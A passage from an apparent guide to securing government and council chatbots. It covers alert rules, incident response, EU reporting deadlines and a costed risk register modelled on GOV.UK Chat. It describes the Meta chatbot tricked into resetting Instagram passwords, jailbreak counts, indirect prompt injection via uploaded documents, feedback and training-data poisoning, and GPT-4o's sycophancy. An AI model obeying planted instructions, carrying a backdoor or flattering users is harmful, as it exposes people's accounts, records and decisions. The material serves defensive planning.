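Requiring both signals removes nearly all the false alerts, but the council misses 43 attacks instead of 5. It will probably still notice most attackers who try repeatedly. It is more likely to miss someone who perfected an attack elsewhere and needs only one message, and that person may be the most dangerous.

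The figure of 20 false alerts also depends on the signals being independent. Angry tenants might both send many messages and use words that the detector flags. If a fifth of the detector's false alerts came from very active accounts, the combined rule would produce 200 false alerts, and only 22% of its alerts would be real.

The rule based on refused requests misses even more attacks, but many of these are less serious. For example, a user can persuade the chatbot to write a rude poem without ever requesting a neighbour's record. The rule also misses attackers who use only permitted actions, for example by booking hundreds of unnecessary repairs, so the council needs a separate alert for unusual numbers of bookings. It would be sensible to send alerts about actions to a person immediately and use the text detector mainly to find accounts that deserve a closer look.

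### The Instagram account thefts

In June 2026, Meta confirmed that hackers had used its AI chatbot to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot into resetting passwords. The trick worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, an extra login check such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

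The abuse lasted for months before it became public in the first week of June. By Saturday 6 June, Meta had fixed the flaw and was notifying victims. The repair took days at most once the campaign was public, so most of the delay was in detection.

It is unclear whether Meta's monitoring played any part in the discovery. Cor E's *How Meta's AI Support Bot Got Tricked Into Hijacking Instagram Accounts* summarises a report by the security news site Krebs on Security. Hackers were reportedly sharing step-by-step instructions on the messaging service Telegram, and had briefly defaced prominent accounts, including that of the Obama White House, with pro-Iranian images. Defacement is hard to miss, but an attacker who only reads someone's messages may leave no visible sign.

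Cor E calls the attack a prompt injection, but a detector for hostile text might not have stopped it, since a thief asking for a password reset can sound like an owner who has lost a password. The resets themselves would have been easier to monitor, for instance by comparing how often owners complained after chatbot resets and after ordinary ones. If the council's chatbot could change tenants' contact details, the council could send a message to the old address after each change and count the replies from tenants who hadn't asked for the change. The council should also have ordinary software check the tenant's identity before any change is made.

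### The first hour of an incident

Suppose a tenant phones the council to say that the chatbot gave her an unfamiliar number for paying rent. Staff begin with triage, which means deciding whether the report is credible, how much harm could follow and whether the problem is still happening. Looking up which page the tenant's answer came from is quicker and more reliable than asking the chatbot the same question again. If the chatbot gives the wrong number one time in five, staff who ask it five times will see only correct answers about a third of the time.

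Staff can start responding to an incident before they know whether an attacker caused it, because a misled customer needs help either way. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is a good starting point for a council's ordinary security staff because it doesn't assume deep knowledge of generative AI. Its example incidents include an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer although nobody had attacked it.

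The next step is containment, or stopping the harm from spreading. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, says in a 2026 presentation about its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It therefore wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Microsoft recommends having at least one containment action that staff can complete within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause.

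| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a tool | Harmful actions through that tool | False answers, and leaks through other routes |
| Withdraw a source | False or hostile text from that source | Copies in saved answers or users' stored memory |
| Switch to another model | Faults specific to the old model | Hostile documents, and any weaknesses of the new model |
| Take the chatbot down | All harm through the chatbot | Harm already done, and the altered page on the website |

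To deal with the wrong phone number, the council should withdraw the payments page straight away. It doesn't need to close the whole chatbot unless it suspects other pages are affected. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't see how far a problem extends may shut down far more than necessary. Good logs can show how far it extends, which helps the council keep the service running as well as investigate the attack.

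CoSAI recommends different containment measures for different system designs, such as resetting memory, quarantining document sources or disabling an agent's tools. Its advice for a basic chatbot is less convincing. It suggests, among other things, lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. This makes answers more predictable, but an attack that already works reliably would probably keep working.

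Somebody must have the authority to act at any hour. In CoSAI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work, and the legal team advises. A small council could name one manager and a deputy, and let either disable a tool without first calling a meeting.

The council also needs a fallback service, such as ordinary website search and a staffed phone line. The fallback mustn't depend on the part that has failed. If the council replaced the chatbot with website search but left the altered page online, tenants would still find the fraudster's number.

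### Evidence, removal and recovery

CoSAI advises copying evidence before containing an incident. This is sensible when copying takes seconds, but the council shouldn't leave a fraudster's number online while someone copies a large database. It can first hide the page showing the number, which preserves the text, then save the page's history, the relevant logs, the document index and the system prompt. It should also suspend automatic deletion of the affected conversations. For a rented model, it can record the model version and request times, and ask the supplier to keep its logs.

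Investigators may use a language model to search these logs, but the logs may contain the attacker's text. An instruction planted in an old message could make the model leave that message out of its summary. CoSAI therefore warns that AI analysis tools can become targets too, and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

Removal means fixing the cause of an incident as well as its visible effects. If the council corrects the phone number but doesn't change the stolen password, the fraudster can alter the number again. The council should change the password, check every other page edited from the same account, and delete the false number from saved answers and stored memory.

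The council can then restore the service in stages, for example by letting the chatbot answer general questions first and payment questions a day later. Microsoft treats close observation after each stage as standard practice. Staff should also contact tenants who received the wrong number, because removing it from the chatbot doesn't help anyone who has already written it down.

### Three recoveries

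Recovery time depends largely on which part of the system is at fault and whether the operator has kept a clean version of it.

| | Hostile document | Poisoned fine-tuned model | Suspected flaw in a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Withdraw the document | Stop using the model | Remove tools and private data |
| What the operator needs | Earlier versions of pages and the index | Earlier models and dated training data | A tested alternative model |
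| Who makes the repair | The operator | The operator | The supplier |
| Likely time | Hours | Hours to restore an old model; days or weeks to retrain | Hours to switch; unknown for a repair |

The hostile document is the easiest case, but restoring an entire old index could bring back documents that the council has deliberately deleted since, including personal data that somebody asked it to erase. The council should keep a list of deletions and reapply them after restoring the index.

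Suppose the council retrains its scam filter every month and learns in June that the poisoned "heron" invoices arrived in March, in a batch of 500 messages. If it has kept dated versions of the model and its training data, it can restore February's model the same day. Checking the March batch at a minute per message takes about eight hours, and the council can then retrain on the clean data. If it has only one combined file of 10,000 messages, checking them takes one person about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Meanwhile, the council would have no trustworthy filter unless it had kept an old one.

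Even after four weeks of reading the data, the council might not find poison as subtle as Phantom Transfer's. If it suspects a particular data supplier and has kept provenance records, discarding everything from that supplier may be quicker and safer.

The third case is the hardest because the council can't inspect or retrain the supplier's model. Suppose the chatbot sometimes ignores its instructions when a message mentions a certain company. This could be a backdoor, a side effect of ordinary training or a coincidence. The council should save examples, report them to the supplier and restrict the model's access while waiting for a response. The supplier may struggle to reproduce the fault, and, as Microsoft points out, there may be no single line of code to fix.

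The council can switch to another model quickly only if it has already tested that model with its own questions and saved attacks, because a new model may handle the system prompt or tools differently. The council also needs to test any repair many times. If a fault used to appear once in 20 tries, about 60 tries in a row without it would be reasonable evidence that it has become rarer.

### Reporting deadlines

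The three European laws discussed earlier have different reporting duties, and one incident can trigger all of them.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to the data protection regulator | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
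| NIS2 | An essential or important organisation, to the national response team or authority | A significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours; notification within 72 hours; final report a month after that |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | Usually 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption to critical infrastructure |

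Under the GDPR, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A company that processes data for someone else, such as a chatbot's host, must tell its customer about a breach without undue delay.

For example, suppose a hospital in the EU learns at 5 p.m. on a Friday that an attacker has manipulated its AI system for prioritising emergency patients and copied their records. Its early warning under NIS2 is due by 5 p.m. on Saturday, and its full NIS2 notification and GDPR report are due by 5 p.m. on Monday. The hospital will probably not know the cause by then, but all three laws allow an organisation to report what it knows and add details later.

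The AI Act's reporting duty falls on the provider, which is usually the developer. A public body also counts as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Keeping an untouched copy of the system makes this rule much easier to follow.

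It is unclear whether this duty has begun. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, notes that July's postponement of the high-risk rules covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in another chapter, so read literally, it already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the European Commission's guidance on the duty as a draft. A provider with a serious incident should ask the authority rather than assume it can wait.

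The GDPR and NIS2 deadlines may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on simplifying both laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) says they want each country to have a single entry point for reports. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the governments also propose longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report. Talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position, and the current duties remain in force.

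A British council would deal mainly with the UK GDPR, which has the same 72-hour deadline. It might not have to report the altered payments page, because the change need not involve personal data, but tenants would still need an immediate warning.

### Review and practice

CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. Its purpose is to find out what allowed the incident to happen and how the response could have been faster, without assigning blame. Each improvement needs an owner and a deadline, and the council should update the likelihood and impact estimates in its risk register.

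Other organisations may face the same attack, so the council should also consider sharing what it learned. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how companies and others can voluntarily share such information with the American government. CoSAI advises removing personal data before sharing, but the work this takes discourages some organisations from sharing anything.

ETSI's standard requires operators to test their incident and recovery plans as well as write them. CoSAI suggests quarterly discussion exercises, which may be too many for a council with one simple chatbot. A yearly exercise would be more realistic, with another whenever the chatbot gains a new tool. It should include a practical test, such as restoring last month's document index on a spare system and timing it. If the plan sets a two-hour limit and the restoration takes nine hours, the council needs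 a faster method or a fallback service that can run all day.

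## A complete assessment worked through: a government chatbot and two riskier versions

GOV.UK Chat is a good starting point because the Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that runs it, has published its design, its pilot results and the instructions for switching it off. GDS has not published a full risk register, so the register below is for an invented service with a similar design.

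### What GDS built and tested

GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages. GDS filters out document types that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages for GOV.UK Chat to answer from. According to DSIT, its model in October 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running in an AWS account that GDS controls. GDS doesn't train the model.

Software searches each question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes two further checks, each requiring an extra call to a language model. One checks the question for jailbreak attempts, and the other checks the answer for problems such as personal data or political rhetoric.

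GDS added the check on answers in 2024, after red teaming exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. *Output guardrails* (2024) explains that the team put all the rules into a single check because separate checks would have been slower and more expensive. But this made the prompt long and complicated, and therefore more likely to fail.

GDS publishes most of the chatbot's code but keeps the prompts private. Its jailbreak testing had shown that anyone who could read the prompts would have "a significant advantage", according to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025). This finding is evidence against mldangelo's view that system prompts hardly need to be secret.

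DSIT declares two risks, jailbreaking and inaccurate answers. To reduce the first, GDS had the chatbot tested by AISI and in an IT Health Check, a government security test. The chatbot was resilient overall in both, but the testers warned that nobody could guarantee every jailbreak would fail. DSIT had acknowledged in 2024 that jailbreaks had worked in internal testing. To reduce inaccuracy, GDS tests answers automatically and by hand, warns users about mistakes, and links each answer to its source pages. These links help users catch the model's mistakes, but not false statements on the pages themselves.

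### What 508 blocked attempts show

The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web pilot and 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app pilot. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across both pilots and says its guardrails prevented them all. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the October 2025 pilot had prevented every attempt.

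GDS doesn't explain how it counted the attempts. If the 508 are the questions the guardrails blocked, the success rate is 100% by definition and doesn't show how many other attempts got through. Staff reviewed 1,084 questions and answers from the web pilot, but if there were ten unnoticed successful jailbreaks among the 23,838 questions, a random sample of that size would have had only about a 37% chance of including at least one.

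If people instead identified all 508 attempts without relying on the guardrails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.6% for attempts like those in the pilots. That would be a good result for a chatbot that can only give information.

The pilots also suggest that ordinary mistakes affect far more people than attacks do. GDS rated 90% of answers accurate, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark, and the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If a similar service received a million such questions a year, it would give about 88,000 inaccurate answers without any attacker (1,000,000 × 0.88 × 0.10). GDS says many of the pilots' inaccurate answers were only incomplete. These errors belong in a safety assessment, but a security team should know about them before it spends heavily on stopping people from sharing a few embarrassing screenshots of the chatbot's answers.

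The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicising it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) still called it experimental.

### A register for a similar service

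Suppose a national advice service runs a chatbot with the same basic design. The chatbot uses a rented model, answers from the service's own pages and has no tools. Users must sign in, and the service stores their conversations for 12 months. The chatbot receives a million questions a year.

The figures in this register are invented, except those from GDS's pilots. The loss figures include losses to the public as well as to the operator. Every value within a range is equally likely, so each expected loss is the product of the two midpoints.

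| Risk | Likelihood in a year | Impact each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user provokes a misleading answer and publicises it | 2–20 times | £500–£1,500 | 11 × £1,000 = £11,000 |
| Someone corrupts a source page | 1–5% | £100,000–£900,000 | 3% × £500,000 = £15,000 |
| Someone steals stored conversations | 1–3% | £500,000–£3.5 million | 2% × £2 million = £40,000 |
| An outsider exploits an ordinary web flaw | 2–10% | £100,000–£900,000 | 6% × £500,000 = £30,000 |
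| Heavy use runs up the model bill | 10–50% | £5,000–£35,000 | 30% × £20,000 = £6,000 |
| A poisoned supplier model gives harmful answers | 0.02–0.18% | £200,000–£1.8 million | 0.1% × £1 million = £1,000 |

The total is £103,000 a year. It would be about £9,500 if every figure were at the bottom of its range and £291,000 if every figure were at the top, though either extreme is unlikely.

The pilots help only with the first risk. At their rate of 508 attempts in 26,508 questions, a million questions would include about 19,000 jailbreak attempts. If 0.6% succeeded, there would be about 110 successes a year, but most people who jailbreak a chatbot would attract no publicity. The range of 2 to 20 allows for this. The likelihood of a poisoned supplier model is the weakest estimate, because nobody has a record of how often this happens.

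The next table shows one further control for each risk. The multiplier in the fourth column is the share of the loss that would remain.

| Risk | Existing controls | Next control, with annual cost | Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked answer | Checks on questions and answers | Rerun saved attacks after every change, £2,000 | £11,000 × 0.5 = £5,500 | Product manager |
| Corrupted page | Publishing permissions | Second approver for contact and payment details, and daily test questions, £5,000 | £15,000 × 0.4 = £6,000 | Head of publishing |
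| Stolen conversations | Personal-data filter, encryption, deletion after 12 months | Delete after three months, £6,000 | £40,000 × 0.4 = £16,000 | Head of data |
| Web flaw | Annual penetration test | Search the code and test access checks at each release, £8,000 | £30,000 × 0.5 = £15,000 | Head of engineering |
| Model bill | Sign-in, rate limits and alerts | Daily limit per account and a monthly cap, £1,000 | £6,000 × 0.2 = £1,200 | Operations manager |
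| Poisoned model | No tools; check on answers | Contract terms on incidents, changes and older versions, £300 | £1,000 × 0.6 = £600 | Contract manager |

Together these controls would cost £22,300 a year and reduce the expected loss from £103,000 to £44,300. Each one prevents more expected loss than it costs, although the contract terms only barely do.

The most valuable defence is to store conversations for less time. GOV.UK Chat keeps them for 12 months, and DSIT warns that clearing the history on a phone doesn't immediately remove it from the server. The filter for personal data looks for common formats, so it would catch an email address but probably not a sentence about somebody's illness. GDS reasonably wants a year of data to find problems that its tests missed. The advice service could keep statistics for a year but delete the conversations after three months.

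Deleting conversations sooner would also reduce the harm from a web flaw. If it cut the average impact by 40%, the expected loss from web flaws would fall to £18,000 before anyone searched the code. Searching the code would then save £9,000 instead of £15,000, barely more than its £8,000 cost. The search would still be worth doing, since a service like this has several places where flaws could appear. *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes an interface for the app, a separate web interface for government departments and an administration site.

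The existing alerts would help staff notice heavy use but would not limit the bill by themselves. *GOV.UK Chat Alerts*, last updated in 2024, describes warnings when usage passes 80% of the model's limit per minute. Someone who stayed just under that level all month could still cost the service a lot of money. According to *Turning GOV.UK Chat off*, GDS also has an off switch, which requires two permissions and a comment recording the reason. The advice service should have somebody with those permissions available at weekends.

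A stricter jailbreak detector would not be worth buying. Even if it prevented half of the remaining provoked answers, it would save only £2,750 a year. If it also blocked 1% of ordinary questions, about 10,000 people a year would not get an answer.

### When the chatbot can read records and submit forms

GOV.UK Chat can't use other departments' services or see the information people have given those departments. Governments are already planning assistants that can do more. Anthropic is helping DSIT build one that guides job seekers through government processes and keeps information about them between visits. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that America.gov launched in September 2026 as an information service, with plans to support forms and renewals from 2027.

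Suppose the advice service has bought the controls in its register and now lets the chatbot read users' official records and submit forms for them. The chance of a theft or a web flaw stays the same, but the impact is much greater because an attacker could reach income, health and bank details.

The chatbot would also read documents that users upload, so outsiders could plant instructions in them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the rates don't show exactly how much more likely indirect attacks are to work. But the gap is a good reason not to reuse the attack success rate from a chatbot that reads only questions and its operator's own pages.

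For the new risk, suppose 20 users a year upload a document containing hostile instructions, 4% of these attacks lead to a harmful form, and each such form costs £10,000 to put right. The expected loss is only £8,000 a year. But a fraudster might instead circulate a popular template that 2,000 people upload. A 5% chance of this in a year adds £40,000 to the expected loss.

| Risk that changes | New calculation | Before | After |
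|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted page, which can now influence forms | 3% × £600,000 | £6,000 | £18,000 |
| Stolen data, now including official records | 2% × £10 million | £16,000 | £200,000 |
| Web flaw | 3% × £5 million | £15,000 | £150,000 |
| Poisoned supplier model, which can now take actions | 0.1% × £10 million | £600 | £10,000 |
| Planted text leads to a harmful form | (20 × 4% × £10,000) + (5% × 2,000 × 4% × £10,000) | None | £48,000 |

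Provoked answers and the model bill stay at £5,500 and £1,200. The total rises from £44,300 to £432,700, nearly ten times as much.

Strict permissions are now the best defence to buy. The records system could give the chatbot a temporary pass that opens only the signed-in user's record and expires when the session ends. Stolen data, web flaws and a poisoned model account for £360,000 of losses. If the pass costs £50,000 a year and prevents 80% of those losses, it would prevent £288,000 of them. The pass would have been useless in the original chatbot, which had no records to protect.

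A confirmation page is also worth buying. Ordinary software, not the model, would show the user exactly what the form contains before sending it. If this costs £10,000 and prevents half of the harmful forms, it saves £24,000. Without the possible template fraud, it would save only £4,000, so the case for it depends on that 5% guess. Either way, the operator should probably require it for changes to bank details.

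Choosing a newer model may also help. On the Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. The Decoder reports a rate of 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. The chatbot would still need the temporary pass, which would protect other people's records if an attack succeeded.

Some of the original chatbot's defences no longer suit the new one. The original could reject any message containing an email address or phone number and advise users not to share personal information, but the new one needs such information to complete a form. The operator therefore has to protect this information instead of keeping it out.

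Responsibility also becomes less clear. CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries, including Britain's NCSC, warn that AI agents can create "accountability gaps". If the chatbot submits a wrong benefits claim, its team and the benefits department might each blame the other's system. The register should name an owner in the department for the records and forms, and that person should have the authority to cut off the chatbot's access.

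### When the operator retrains on user feedback

Now suppose the advice service keeps its original information-only chatbot but retrains the model every week on users' conversations and ratings. It would need a model it can train. Users can now influence the training data directly, so the operator, as well as the supplier, has to guard against poisoning.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could poison a model this way. The simulated attacker could prompt the model to choose between a true statement and a false one, then rate the false one positively, but couldn't write the training answers. In one multiple-choice test about financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training that included 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones.

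The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False claims about the news or an imaginary animal mostly did not appear with up to 2,000 poisoned examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. A preference for insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. The main experiments used a small model with 7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker with another common training method. A chatbot that receives the correct page with every question may also be harder to mislead, but Hillel and colleagues didn't test this.

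A determined user could still supply a large share of the data. A million questions a year is about 19,200 a week. If users rate 5% of the answers, the operator gets about 960 ratings a week to train on. One person who added 100 dishonest ratings that week would account for more than 9% of the data.

Feedback can also damage a model without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, along with several other changes. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

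OpenAI began the release on a Thursday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old model, which took about a day. An operator that retrained every week could easily spend most of a cycle collecting ratings on a faulty model, then use those ratings to train the next model.

Suppose the chance of successful feedback poisoning is 5–35% a year, with an average of 20%, and the average impact is £300,000. This adds £60,000 to the expected loss, a hundred times the £600 from a poisoned supplier model. The risk from stolen conversations also grows, because the operator has to keep dated copies of its training data to be able to undo poisoning, and so can no longer delete every conversation after three months. If this returns the average impact of theft to £2 million, the expected loss from theft goes back up from £16,000 to £40,000. The total expected loss is now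 £128,300.

The operator has two main ways to respond:

- **Keep retraining, with defences.** It could hold ratings for review, limit each account's contribution, test every new model with experts as well as fixed questions, and keep old models. If this costs £35,000 and prevents 70% of the poisoning loss, it saves £42,000.
- **Use feedback without training on it.** Staff could read the poor ratings, then correct pages, prompts or search settings. This might cost £15,000 a year, and it would remove both the poisoning risk and the need to keep conversations for longer.

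With weekly retraining, the operator would pay £35,000 for defences and still face £18,000 in poisoning losses and £24,000 in extra theft losses, a total of £77,000. The alternative costs £15,000, so retraining would have to produce at least £62,000 a year more in benefits to be worthwhile. GDS has improved GOV.UK Chat's accuracy from 76% to 90% without training its own model, so an operator should try the simpler approach first.

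Retraining also changes the value of other defences. The operator can now scan the weights for backdoors, because it has the model's files. A contract that lets it return to the supplier's older model becomes less useful, because going back would discard the operator's own training.

### If the poisoning estimate is ten times wrong

The least certain likelihood in the original register is the 0.1% chance that a poisoned supplier model causes harm. The table shows how much four possible defences would save if the true figure were ten times lower or higher.

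The specialist test would look for backdoors in the rented model's outputs and prevent a quarter of the £600 loss that remains after the contract terms. The second model would come from a different supplier and check each action the form-filling chatbot takes. At 3p for each of 200,000 sessions, it would cost £6,000 a year and prevent half of the poisoning loss that remains after the temporary passes.

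| Defence and annual cost | Saving at 0.01% | Saving at 0.1% | Saving at 1% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot: contract terms, £300 | £40 | £400 | £4,000 | Buy, unless the chance is very low |
| Original chatbot: specialist test, £20,000 | £15 | £150 | £1,500 | Never buy |
| Form-filling chatbot: temporary passes, £50,000 | £280,800 | £288,000 | £360,000 | Always buy |
| Form-filling chatbot: second model, £6,000 | £100 | £1,000 | £10,000 | Buy only if the chance is high |

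The two largest decisions stay the same whether the estimates are raised or lowered. The temporary passes are worth buying even if nobody poisons the supplier's model, because they also protect records from thieves and web flaws. The specialist test costs too much for a chatbot that can only give information, even at the highest estimate.

The second model is the only purchase that a higher estimate would justify. It would pay for itself at a likelihood of 0.6% or more, so the operator could leave it out for now and reconsider if investigators found a poisoned model in public use. The decision not to retrain every week doesn't depend on this estimate, because the people who could poison the feedback are the operator's own users.
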